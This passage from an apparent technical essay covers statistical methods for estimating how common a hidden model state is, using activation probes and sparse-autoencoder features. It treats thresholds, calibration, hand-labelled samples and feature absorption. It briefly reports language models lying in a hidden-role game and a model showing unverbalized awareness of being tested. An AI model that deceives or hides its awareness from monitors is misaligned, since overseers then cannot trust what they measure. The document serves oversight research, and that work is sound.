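An estimate from a strict threshold also depends more on the known positives being typical of real cases. Suppose real cases score lower than induced ones, so that sensitivity is really 72% at the loose threshold and 25% at the strict one. (Bell curves fitted to the original rates give roughly these values if real cases score lower by half the standard deviation of the negatives' scores.) If we correct with the old rates, the loose threshold gives an estimate of 1.6%, and the strict one gives 1.0%, which is more precise but further from the truth.

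Prevalence can be estimated from the share of scores in any region, not just the share above a cut-off. Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, compare the share of scores in a chosen region with the shares expected among positives and among negatives, then search for the region that gives the estimate the smallest variance. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator with "in the region" in place of "flagged". A cut-off that is good for classifying individual cases may be poor for estimating prevalence.

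### The operating points in probe papers

Most probe papers choose thresholds for monitoring, so the error rates they publish are often unsuitable for correcting a flagged rate. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for its deception probes, and sets the threshold to give 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception. But to correct the flagged rate among responses to deception tests, we need the false positive rate among the honest responses to those tests. If a probe has a sensitivity of 95% and flags 6% of responses, the corrected estimate is 5.3% with a false positive rate of 1%, but 1.1% with a false positive rate of 5%.

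Gaps of that size are realistic. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction for compliance and a threshold in each of 20 domains, then tested each direction and threshold in the other 19. The directions carried over well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 in all 380 cases, but the thresholds did not. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate in their own domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and more than 25% in the worst twentieth of cases.

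It is difficult to choose a threshold for the AgentDecept probe because Zhang and colleagues count detections per transcript but false alarms per turn. The probe's sensitivity is 18.9% when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of turns, 56.8% at 2%, and 100% at 5%. The probe flags a transcript if its highest token score exceeds the threshold, and transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the 1% and 2% thresholds would wrongly flag 14.9% and 27.6% of transcripts.

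The AUROC of 0.979 is evidence that the true rates are much lower, provided it describes the same 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts. AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false positive rate, so an area of only 0.021 lies above the curve. Loosening the threshold never lowers sensitivity, so if sensitivity is 18.9% at a false positive rate of x, it is at most 18.9% at any lower rate, and an area of at least 0.811 × x lies above the curve. That area cannot exceed 0.021, so x is at most 2.6%. The same argument gives at most 4.9% for the other threshold.

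False alarms must therefore cluster in a few transcripts, but even this narrower range is too wide for estimating prevalence. Suppose the probe flags 5% of new transcripts at the threshold with 56.8% sensitivity. The corrected prevalence is 5.5% if the false positive rate per transcript is 2%, and 0.2% if it is 4.9%. Zhang and colleagues could resolve this by publishing how many of the 295 negatives the probe flagged.

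*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The best probe detects 43% of these at a 1% false positive rate. The paper suggests running it at a 20–40% false positive rate, as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. This makes sense for monitoring, but not for estimating the prevalence of a rare state from the flags alone. Estimating a 20% false positive rate from 1,000 known negatives would by itself add a standard error of at least 1.5 percentage points to a prevalence estimate of 2%.

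### Setting the threshold before looking

If we try several thresholds on the transcripts we want to count and keep the one whose estimate looks best, we bias the result, because the corrected estimates differ by chance. In the worked example, always reporting the larger of the two estimates would give 2.3% on average instead of 2%, and trying more thresholds would increase the bias.

We can still compute the estimate at several thresholds as a check, as long as we have already decided which one to report. If the error rates are right, the estimates should agree to within sampling error. Suppose an update to the model raises every score by half a standard deviation. The loose threshold then gives about 11% and the strict one about 6%. Chance differences between them are typically only 0.85 points, so this gap should make us doubt the error rates. But the check misses smaller problems, such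 as the one with faint cases, where the estimates of 1.6% and 1.0% differ by only 0.6 points.

Using the same known negatives to choose the threshold and measure its false positive rate can mislead us in a similar way. If we set the threshold just above the highest score among 300 negatives, the measured rate is zero. But a new negative has a 1 in 301 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected false positive rate is 0.33%. That is a serious error for a state that occurs in 1% of transcripts. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of negatives and measure the false positive rate on another.

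Splitting the negatives is a problem when there are few of them, since a strict threshold already depends on only the highest scores. With 200 negatives and a target false positive rate of 0.5%, the natural threshold is the highest score among them. The true false positive rate at that threshold has an expected value of 0.5%, but its 95% range is 0.01% to 1.8%.

Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, studied this problem for COVID-19 antibody tests. Some methods fit a bell curve to all the negatives and read the cut-off from its tail. Pugh and colleagues instead model only the tail. They take the readings above the 90th percentile and assume that these thin out exponentially. A specificity of 99.5% leaves 0.5% of all negatives above the cut-off, which is one in 20 of this top tenth, so the cut-off is:

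cut-off = 90th percentile + ln(20) × average excess over the 90th percentile

Since ln(20) is about 3, a 90th percentile of 2.0 and an average excess of 0.4 give a cut-off of 2.0 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2. The method uses the 20 highest-scoring of 200 negatives instead of one or two, but it relies on the assumed shape of the tail being right.

In simulations with 50 or 200 negatives, the tail method generally came closest to the correct cut-off. But every method set the cut-off too low on average, so specificity fell short of the target. Pugh and colleagues used the target itself as the specificity when correcting the prevalence, which avoids splitting the negatives but carries this error into the corrected estimate. In the worked example, assuming a false positive rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 0.7% would raise the strict estimate from 2% to 2.4%.

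They recommend a lower specificity for estimating prevalence, which seems to contradict the worked example, but their own results are mixed. With 200 controls of each kind, a true prevalence of 5% and cut-offs read directly from the sorted negatives, a specificity target of 95% gave a smaller typical error than 99.5% for the test that separated the groups poorly (1.7 percentage points against 2.1). For the test that separated them well, the 99.5% target gave the smaller error (1.2 against 1.5). The choice therefore depends on how much sensitivity is lost at the stricter threshold.

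Their data from nursing staff show the danger of giving up too much sensitivity. At the 99.5% target, the cut-offs for the weaker test ranged from 1.8 to 4.6, depending on the method, and the corrected prevalence ranged from 29% to 64%. The estimates above 60% came from cut-offs with a sensitivity of about 30%, where the slope is so small that any mismatch between the controls and the staff has a magnified effect on the estimate. At the 95% target, the corrected prevalence ranged only from 29% to 37%.

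### Averaging calibrated scores

A threshold treats a score barely above it the same as the highest score in the collection. We can avoid choosing a threshold by turning each score into a probability that the state is present and averaging the probabilities. The average equals the prevalence if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the state is present in 30% of the transcripts assigned a probability of 30%.

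Raw probe scores are rarely calibrated. The usual remedy, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the reference labels:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a × raw score + b)</sup>)

Here a stretches the scale and b shifts it. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies. The average score can differ from the true prevalence by at most this much. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the error was 2.3 points within a domain but 15.6 points across domains. Even within a domain, the estimate for a state with a prevalence of 1% could be off by more than the prevalence itself.

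Calibration is also tied to the prevalence in the data used for it, and validation sets for rare states are often half positives. Suppose a probe gives only three different scores, and we calibrate them on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The top score goes to 600 positives and 10 negatives, so its calibrated value is 600/610, or 98.4%. The middle one goes to 300 positives and 90 negatives (76.9%), and the lowest to 100 positives and 900 negatives (10%). We then apply the probe to 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% have the state:

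| Calibrated score | Transcripts with the state | Transcripts without it | Actual share with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 60 | 99 | 37.7% |
| 76.9% | 30 | 891 | 3.3% |
| 10.0% | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

The probe scores each kind of transcript as before, but when the prevalence is 1%, the average score is 17.6%. Most of the excess comes from the 8,910 ordinary transcripts that each score 10%.

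*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* gives calibration curves for three probe designs, plotting their scores against the share of conversations that GPT-4o labelled high-stakes. Most of the curves lie above the diagonal, so the probes mostly underestimate the stakes. The fit was worst on mental-health texts, where the probes also ranked conversations poorly, and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test conversations, too few to draw a reliable curve.

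But the researchers had balanced every collection to contain 50% high-stakes conversations, and had removed the ambiguous ones. Suppose half of the conversations that score 30% in such a collection are high-stakes, which means the score is too low. If only 5% of all conversations are high-stakes in deployment, then only 5% of those that score 30% are high-stakes, and the same score is six times too high.

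### Adjusting the scores to a new base rate

If we know the new prevalence, Bayes' theorem corrects the scores. Let s be a score calibrated where a share q of transcripts had the state, and let p be the share in the new collection. Then:

adjusted score = s × (p/q) / [s × (p/q) + (1 − s) × (1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With q = 50% and p = 1%, this turns the three scores in the table into the values in its last column, but p is the number we are trying to find.

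Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker solved this in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts by guessing that p equals q. It adjusts every score with the formula above, takes the average of the adjusted scores as the new guess for p, and repeats until p stops changing. The update step for N transcripts is:

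new p = (adjusted score<sub>1</sub> + … + adjusted score<sub>N</sub>) / N

Each update either raises the probability of the observed scores under the current guess or leaves it unchanged. In our example, p goes from 50% to 17.6%, 7.4%, 4.0%, 2.7% and 2.0%, and reaches 1.0% after about 15 updates. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five updates in their simulations, but the true share there was at least 10%. For a state as rare as the one in our example, stopping after five updates would give about twice the estimate that 15 updates give.

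*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, a 2017 paper, proves that the algorithm finds the true prevalence if the scores are exact, the data are unlimited, and only the base rate has changed. Estimates from real scores are less accurate. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and applied it to collections with other proportions. The average estimate was 14.7% when the true share was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%, both too close to the 50% in the training data.

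The Rogan–Gladen correction, which they call the confusion matrix method, did worse, giving an estimate of 18.1% when the true rate was 10%. This is weak evidence against it, because they measured its error rates on the network's training data. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, so the correction used error rates that were too low. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes both methods as the state of the art. It also points out that later papers rarely mention a condition in the original paper, that the scores must be reasonably accurate probabilities.

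This condition matters a lot for rare states. Suppose the probe in our example is slightly overconfident, so every score implies twice the correct odds. The scores become 99.2%, 87.0% and 18.2%. Their order doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either, but the algorithm converges to 4.4% instead of 1%.

Temperature scaling, a popular way of calibrating scores, can't remove such an error because it stretches or shrinks the scale without shifting it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling left a classifier's average predictions systematically different from the true class proportions, even on new images of the same kind. Platt scaling includes the shift b, so it is the better choice before running the algorithm.

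### Comparing whole distributions

Another way to avoid a threshold is to sort transcripts into bins by score, without treating the scores as probabilities. The share of new transcripts in each bin must be a weighted average of the share among positives and the share among negatives, and the estimated prevalence is the weight on positives that best fits the bins. *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests* (Bouman, Riou and colleagues, 2021) similarly fits a mixture to antibody levels without dividing people into positive and negative.

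Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use eight bins, each with an equal number of validation examples. Their Bayesian model estimates the prevalence along with both sets of bin shares, so the interval includes the uncertainty from the validation set. When they shifted a classifier's scores towards the positive class, the estimates didn't change, whereas bins of equal width gave increasingly large errors. Bins with equal counts therefore protect against a probe that is overconfident everywhere, but not against a shift that affects only the new transcripts, since these would land in the wrong bins.

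Their intervals were narrower than those of the other methods when the classifier was good (an AUROC of 0.86 or more) and the validation set was more than half the size of the collection being counted. In our example with thresholds, the validation set was only a ninth the size of the collection, which is probably more typical for probes. With relatively few labels, the advantage tended to disappear, and the EM algorithm's errors were often as small or smaller. Most of the tests also spread the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100%, so they provide limited evidence about a state that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

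Methods that use the whole distribution also need validation positives that resemble the real cases. In the three-score example, suppose the real cases score lower than the known ones, with 30% getting the top score, 40% the middle one and 30% the lowest. The EM algorithm then gives an estimate of 0.5%, half the true prevalence, even though the scores were perfectly calibrated on the validation set. Fitting the three bins with the validation shares has the same problem, because both methods rely on positives that don't resemble the cases we want to count.

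## Checking a sample of the transcripts by hand

We can use error rates measured elsewhere to correct the fraction of transcripts a probe flags, but only if those rates hold for the transcripts we are counting, and we usually can't tell whether they do. We can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of those transcripts. The probe's error rates in the sample will match its error rates in the whole collection, apart from sampling error.

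We can estimate the rate from such a sample alone, using the share of positive labels. If 20 of 500 labels are positive, the estimate is 4.0%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 5.7%. The probe has also scored thousands of unlabelled transcripts, and its flags there give some further information about the rate.

### Adding the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

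estimate = flagged rate on all transcripts + average of (label − flag) on the labelled ones

The label and the flag are each 1 or 0, so the label minus the flag is +1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when they agree. The average of this difference estimates how far the flagged rate is from the true rate.

Suppose the probe flags 5.0% of 10,000 transcripts. Among the 500 we label, it flags 26 and we find 20 positives. The average difference is (20 − 26)/500, or −1.2 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.0 − 1.2 = 3.8%.

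Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on galaxy images, using an image classifier where we use a probe. They needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without the classifier.

The precision depends on how often the flags and labels disagree. With n labelled transcripts and N transcripts scored by the probe, the variance is approximately:

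variance = variance of (label − flag) / n + variance of flag / N

Suppose that 16 of the 26 flagged transcripts are among the 20 positives, so the probe missed four positives and raised ten false alarms. The standard error is then 0.78 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2.3% to 5.3%. We would need about 635 labels to get the same precision without the probe, so using it has saved us about 135 labels.

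The formula can also make an estimate worse. Each disagreement between the probe and the hand labels adds noise, and when a state is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the prevalence is 1% and the probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, the probe is wrong about 2.2% of transcripts. With 500 labels, the standard error is 0.68 percentage points with the probe and 0.44 without it.

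### How much a flag is worth

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the probe an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = share of positive labels + λ × (flagged rate on all transcripts − flagged rate on the labelled ones)

With λ = 0 we ignore the probe, and with λ = 1 we get the previous formula. In our example, the labelled sample has slightly more flags than the collection (5.2% against 5.0%), so it probably has slightly too many positives as well. The value of λ determines how much we lower the estimate to correct for this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the probe's predictions are biased. In practice we estimate the best λ from the labels, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

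*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when labels and flags are both yes or no, the best weight is the share of flagged transcripts that are positive minus the share of unflagged transcripts that are positive, reduced slightly because the number of transcripts is finite. Here those shares are 16/26 and 4/474, which gives a weight λ of about 0.58. The plain formula counts every extra flag as a full extra case, although only about six in ten flagged transcripts are positive. With this weight, the estimate is 3.9% and its standard error falls to 0.65 percentage points, about what 900 labels alone would give. In the example with a 1% prevalence, this weight gives a standard error of 0.39 points, slightly lower than that from the labels alone.

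We can also use the probe's scores instead of flags. In an earlier example where the prevalence was 1%, scores calibrated on a half-positive validation set averaged 17.6%. In a random labelled sample, we would find a gap of about 16.6 points between scores and labels, and the formula would subtract it. Chen and colleagues simulated predictions that took three values. Estimating the average outcome separately for each value gave the narrowest intervals when the outcome did not rise in a straight line with the prediction.

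### The same labels in the Rogan–Gladen formula

We could instead use the 500 labels to measure the probe's sensitivity (16 of 20) and false positive rate (10 of 480), then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. All four methods give similar estimates, but they differ in precision:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.0% | 0.88 points | 2.3–5.7% |
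| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7% | 0.95 points | 1.9–5.6% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.8% | 0.78 points | 2.3–5.3% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 3.9% | 0.65 points | 2.6–5.2% |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the plain prediction-powered estimate is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the detector is perfect, and that no method that uses only the labels and flags can beat the tuned version. Rogan–Gladen can even do worse than the labels alone, as it does here. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which it does better than the labels alone. For a probe with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, the prevalence has to be between about 4.4% and 72%, even with unlimited unlabelled transcripts. They tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition.

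In these comparisons, every method uses the same random sample. Rogan–Gladen can also use labels from elsewhere. With 100 known positives and 5,000 known negatives, its standard error in our example would be 0.42 points, smaller than any in the table. That figure can be trusted only if the 5,000 negatives resemble the negatives in our collection.

The prediction-powered estimate instead requires the average of label minus flag to be the same in the labelled sample as in the collection. A random sample guarantees this, apart from chance variation, but a validation set built to be half positive does not. With the same probe, such a set has 50% positive labels and 41% flags, so the average difference is +9 points. Adding 9 points to a flagged rate of 5% gives an estimate of 14%, when the true prevalence is about 3.85%.

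Angelopoulos and colleagues ran into this problem when they used labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, because the proportion of plankton to other matter had changed. They switched to a method that reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction when there are two classes.

A random sample can still mislead in two ways. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that intervals come out too narrow if the labelled examples also helped to train the predictor. Using the 500 transcripts to choose the probe's threshold carries the same risk. The paper also finds that every method, including using the labels alone, is biased when an example's chance of being labelled depends on what the label would be. This could easily happen if labellers skip ambiguous transcripts, since those may contain the state more often than the rest.

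### What carries over from judges to probes

Most of the 2026 work on these estimators concerns language models that grade other models' answers. The algebra applies to any yes/no detector, so the proofs also hold for probes, but the measured differences in interval width do not carry over. On Chatbot Arena data, with fewer than 50 labels for each pair of models, Chen and colleagues got 90% intervals that averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points for the tuned estimate. But the judges' slopes (sensitivity + specificity − 1) were only 0.14 to 0.46, and the true shares were close to 50%. In our example, with a slope of 0.78, the Rogan–Gladen interval is only about one and a half times as wide as the tuned one. Their simulations also went no lower than a prevalence of 10%, so they do not show how well the intervals perform for a state that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

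If a detector's error rates are the same for every model, Rogan–Gladen needs only one set of labels, but the prediction-powered estimate needs new labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if we apply one model's labels to another, the prediction-powered estimate is unbiased only when λ is 1 divided by the slope, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen.

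Fiedler also shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one model can give a badly wrong estimate for another. A judge graded the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of them, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate using the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 was 24.4%. The tuned estimate, which used the same total number of labels but took half from each model, was 80.7%, with an interval from 71.7% to 89.0%. Even with labels from Gemma 3 alone, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 0 to 100%, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (a slope of about 0.09).

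Reusing old error rates is probably riskier for probes than for judges. Lee and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that the same judge, with the same prompt, grades both sets of answers. A judge reads text, so replacing the model under study changes the judge's input but not the judge. A probe usually reads the activations of the model under study, so replacing that model changes part of the measuring instrument. In Shire and Kim's tests, the worst update raised a probe's false positive rate from about 1% to 15%. If the true prevalence were 1% and the probe's sensitivity 80%, Rogan–Gladen with the old rates would then give an estimate of about 19%. Fresh labels would avoid this bias, but so many false alarms would still make the probe nearly useless.

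### Labelling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately

If 5% of transcripts are flagged, a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 flagged ones. When a state is rare, we may therefore want to choose how many flagged and unflagged transcripts to label. We draw a random sample from each group, find the share of positives in each sample, and average the two shares, weighting each by the total number of transcripts in its group.

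Suppose the probe flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts, and we check 250 flagged and 250 unflagged ones. Of the flagged transcripts, 180 have the state (72%), and of the unflagged ones, two do (0.8%):

estimate = 5% × 72% + 95% × 0.8% = 3.60% + 0.76% = 4.4%

The labels need to be weighted because we checked flagged transcripts far more often than unflagged ones. Of the 500 labels, 182 are positive, but that 36% is far above the prevalence. Estimates of the probe's error rates need the same weights. The probe flagged 180 of the 182 positives, which gives an unweighted sensitivity of 99%. After weighting, there are about 360 flagged cases and 76 missed ones, so the sensitivity is 83%.

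The two missed cases account for a sixth of the estimate but about 93% of its variance. Each represents 38 transcripts, because we checked 250 of the 9,500 unflagged ones, whereas each confirmed flag represents two. If we had found no missed cases, the estimate would be 3.6%, and if we had found four, it would be 5.1%. The usual standard error is 0.55 points, but it relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for a count as small as two. An exact 95% interval for the share of unflagged transcripts that are missed cases is 0.1% to 2.9%. Even if we knew exactly what share of flags were correct, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.3%.

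More of the labels should therefore go to the transcripts that the probe did not flag, even though nearly all of those labels will be negative. For a fixed number of labels, the best share for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Here that means labeling about 105 flagged and 395 unflagged transcripts, which would reduce the standard error from 0.55 points with an even split to 0.48. A simple random sample of 500 with the same weighting would give about 0.59, only slightly worse than the even split.

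We can also divide the unflagged transcripts by score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into equally large groups by a judge's confidence, estimates the failure rate in each group and adds up the weighted rates. Within each group, it also restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which adds a small bias but reduces noise. When labels were scarce, this approach estimated how often a model gave unsafe answers with a mean squared error more than 30% lower than that of existing methods. The paper's analysis also shows that the false positive rate matters more than sensitivity when failures are rare. At a 4% failure rate, a wrong assumption about the false positive rate distorts the estimate 24 times as much as an equally large mistake about sensitivity.

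For a rare state, groups of unequal size are probably better, because most cases are in a small group with high scores. Suppose 60 of our 76 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Checking 100 flagged transcripts, 150 of those 1,000 and 250 of the remaining 8,500 would reduce the standard error to 0.38 points. But we would probably find no cases among the last 250. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 100 missed cases among the 8,500, or a full percentage point of prevalence.

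### Why the top of the list is not enough

Researchers often read only the transcripts with the highest scores because they expect to find cases there. This is a good way to find examples, but we can't use it to estimate how common the state is. Suppose we read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts out of 10,000 and find the state in 48. We then know that at least 0.48% of the collection has the state, but the other 9,950 transcripts could contain no further cases or thousands.

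Checking a random sample of all the flagged transcripts gives more information, but still only a lower limit on the prevalence. If the probe flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts and 72% of the flags are correct, about 360 flagged transcripts have the state, so the prevalence is at least about 3.6%. It is about 3.6% if the probe missed no cases, but 13.1% if 10% of the unflagged transcripts also have the state. Our check of the flagged transcripts would give the same result either way.

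Weighting can't correct a sample that contains only flagged transcripts. In the stratified sample, every unflagged transcript had a 250 in 9,500 chance of selection, so we could multiply what we found by 38. If we read only flagged transcripts, the others have no chance of selection, and we have no labels from them to multiply. Epidemiologists call the resulting error verification bias. It commonly arises when doctors biopsy only patients who test positive, which leaves the missed cases uncounted and makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

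Even a small random sample of unflagged transcripts is therefore useful. If we check 100 and find no cases, then by the rule of three, probably less than about 3% of unflagged transcripts are cases. The prevalence is then probably between 3.6% and 6.5%, whereas the upper limit without the sample was 98.6%.

### The labeller's own mistakes

All these methods estimate the share of transcripts that the labeller would call positive if they read them all. In work on language-model judges, that share is often the real target, because the question is which answers people prefer. For a hidden state, the label is only a proxy, and the methods correct the probe's errors relative to the labeller but not the labeller's own errors.

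These errors matter most among the unflagged transcripts. At the 0.74% error rate that Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated for their labels, a labeller would wrongly label an average of 1.85 transcripts as positive in a set of 250 that contains no real cases. Both missed cases in the stratified example could easily be labelling mistakes, so it is worth checking every positive among the unflagged transcripts a second time, more carefully.

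A labeller who can't see the state does more harm. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions of the model's activations showed awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns, while its replies showed it in 1.1%. Suppose we label a random sample of turns by reading only the replies. The average of label minus flag is then about −5.7 points, and the corrected estimate is 1.1%. This correction treats every unverbalized suspicion as a false alarm, so it removes the cases we wanted to count. More labels would narrow the interval around 1.1% but wouldn't fix this error.

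False alarms that the labeller shares with the probe also stay in the estimate, because label minus flag is zero for them.

The method is most useful when a good label exists but costs too much to apply to every transcript. For example, rerunning each conversation several times without the pressure to lie may be affordable for 500 transcripts but not for 10,000. No label of that quality exists yet for evaluation awareness. We could correct the estimate again for the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, but we would have to measure those on other transcripts and assume they are the same on these.

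## Counting with sparse features

Training a probe takes labelled examples, which are hard to get for a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its dictionary of features without labels. To count occurrences of the state, we look for a feature that seems to represent it, then flag every transcript in which that feature fires. The feature still makes mistakes, and the usual way of choosing it can reveal false positives but leaves misses almost untested.

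### What the strongest activations leave out

A new feature has only a number. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes the standard way to label one. A language model reads texts on which the feature fired, including those where it fired most strongly, and writes a description. Another model then uses the description to predict which of 14 texts activate the feature. Four do, and the other ten are random.

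If the feature fires strongly on unrelated texts, no short description will fit it, so this procedure tests for false positives. Misses, which are texts that have the concept but don't activate the feature, can appear only among the random texts. If 2% of texts have the concept and the feature misses 30% of these, only about one test in 17 will contain a miss. The procedure also barely tests weak activations, which we count if we flag every value above zero.

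Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses directly. They showed a language model 15 texts that had activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Google's Gemma 2. Among the 1,347 features whose descriptions had predicted activations well, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain this, because people who didn't know each text's source judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

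Most features did well on this test, but features for hidden states may do worse. Tian and colleagues discarded nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones and those that often failed to fire on shortened texts. A feature for evaluation awareness might well be rare and dependent on a long context. The new texts also resembled texts that already activated the feature, so if a feature labelled "suspects a test" fires only on exam questions, this method measures how reliably it detects exam questions rather than suspicion.

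Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, started from the concept instead. They asked Claude to rate how relevant snippets of text were to topics such as neuroscience and transit infrastructure, then checked whether features that an earlier study had presented as representing those topics fired on them. They mostly didn't, even on snippets rated 9 or 10 out of 10. For example, the neuroscience feature didn't fire on a snippet explaining why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue.

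### What the misses do to a count

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 transcripts have a state, and that a feature for it has a sensitivity of 70% (machine-learning writers call this recall) and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

flagged rate = 70% × 2% + 0.1% × 98% = 1.4% + 0.1% = 1.5%

The feature flags 140 of the 200 transcripts with the state and about ten of those without it. About 93% of its flags are correct, so anyone who reads the flagged transcripts will think it is an excellent detector, but the flagged rate is a quarter below the true prevalence.

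A false positive rate of 0.1% per transcript is also hard to achieve, because features fire on individual tokens. If each transcript has 1,000 tokens and errors are independent, the feature can wrongly fire on only about one token in a million.

### How a specific feature takes over cases of a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one source of misses by studying an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. One feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", and a feature for that specific word fires instead.

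A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately with few active features. The activation for "short" contains a direction for the word itself and another for starting with S. Because "short" always starts with S, training can add the S direction to the "short" feature. That feature then reconstructs both parts, and the separate S feature can stay at zero. The reconstruction is just as accurate but uses one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this effect absorption.

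The "short" feature points about a fifth as strongly in the S direction as the S feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

They reproduced the effect in a simulation with known features. One feature was present in 25% of activations and another in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both perfectly. When the rarer one occurred only together with the common one, the unit for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. A count based on that unit would have no false positives but would give 20% instead of 25%.

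*SAEBench* measures absorption in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe to recognise words that start with S, and treat its direction as the true one.
2. Find the sparse feature that best identifies these words. Add further features as long as each raises F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. These are the main features.
3. For each test word that the probe classifies correctly, measure how much the main features contribute along the probe's direction (M) and how much other features contribute (A).
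4. If the main features supply less than the activation contains, give the word a score of A / (A + M). Otherwise give it zero. Then average over all the words.

If M is 3 and A is 1, the word scores 0.25. The average score can differ from the share of cases that the main features miss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) gives an example where the two are equal. A feature fires on seven of ten S words but not on "short", "small" or "sound", which other features cover, so its sensitivity is 70% and absorption is 30%. But if the feature fired on all ten words and supplied 70% of the S direction on each, with other features supplying the rest, absorption would still be 30% while sensitivity would be 100%.

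*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separately reports full absorption, in which the main features are close to zero and one other feature explains at least 40% of the direction. This measure is closer to what we need for counting, but it can still leave out misses in which several features together explain the direction.

### Split and missing features

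A dictionary may also have several narrow features for a concept but none that covers all of it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into features for commas, periods and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for capital and lower-case L. Counting with only one would miss every word of the other kind, but this is easier to fix than absorption because both features are easy to recognise.

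A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature for the state we want, but that feature may miss more cases. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption also grew with dictionary size, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which encourage general features by training the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations on its own. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size even in Matryoshka autoencoders.

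Some concepts may have no feature. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 language models in a game where a player could win by lying about a secret role, and every model lied at least once. In a public dictionary for Gemma 2, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire on most of the lies. These features may represent text about deception, and a lie need not mention deception. The results are preliminary, with two to 30 trials per model, but using these features to count lies would have greatly undercounted them.

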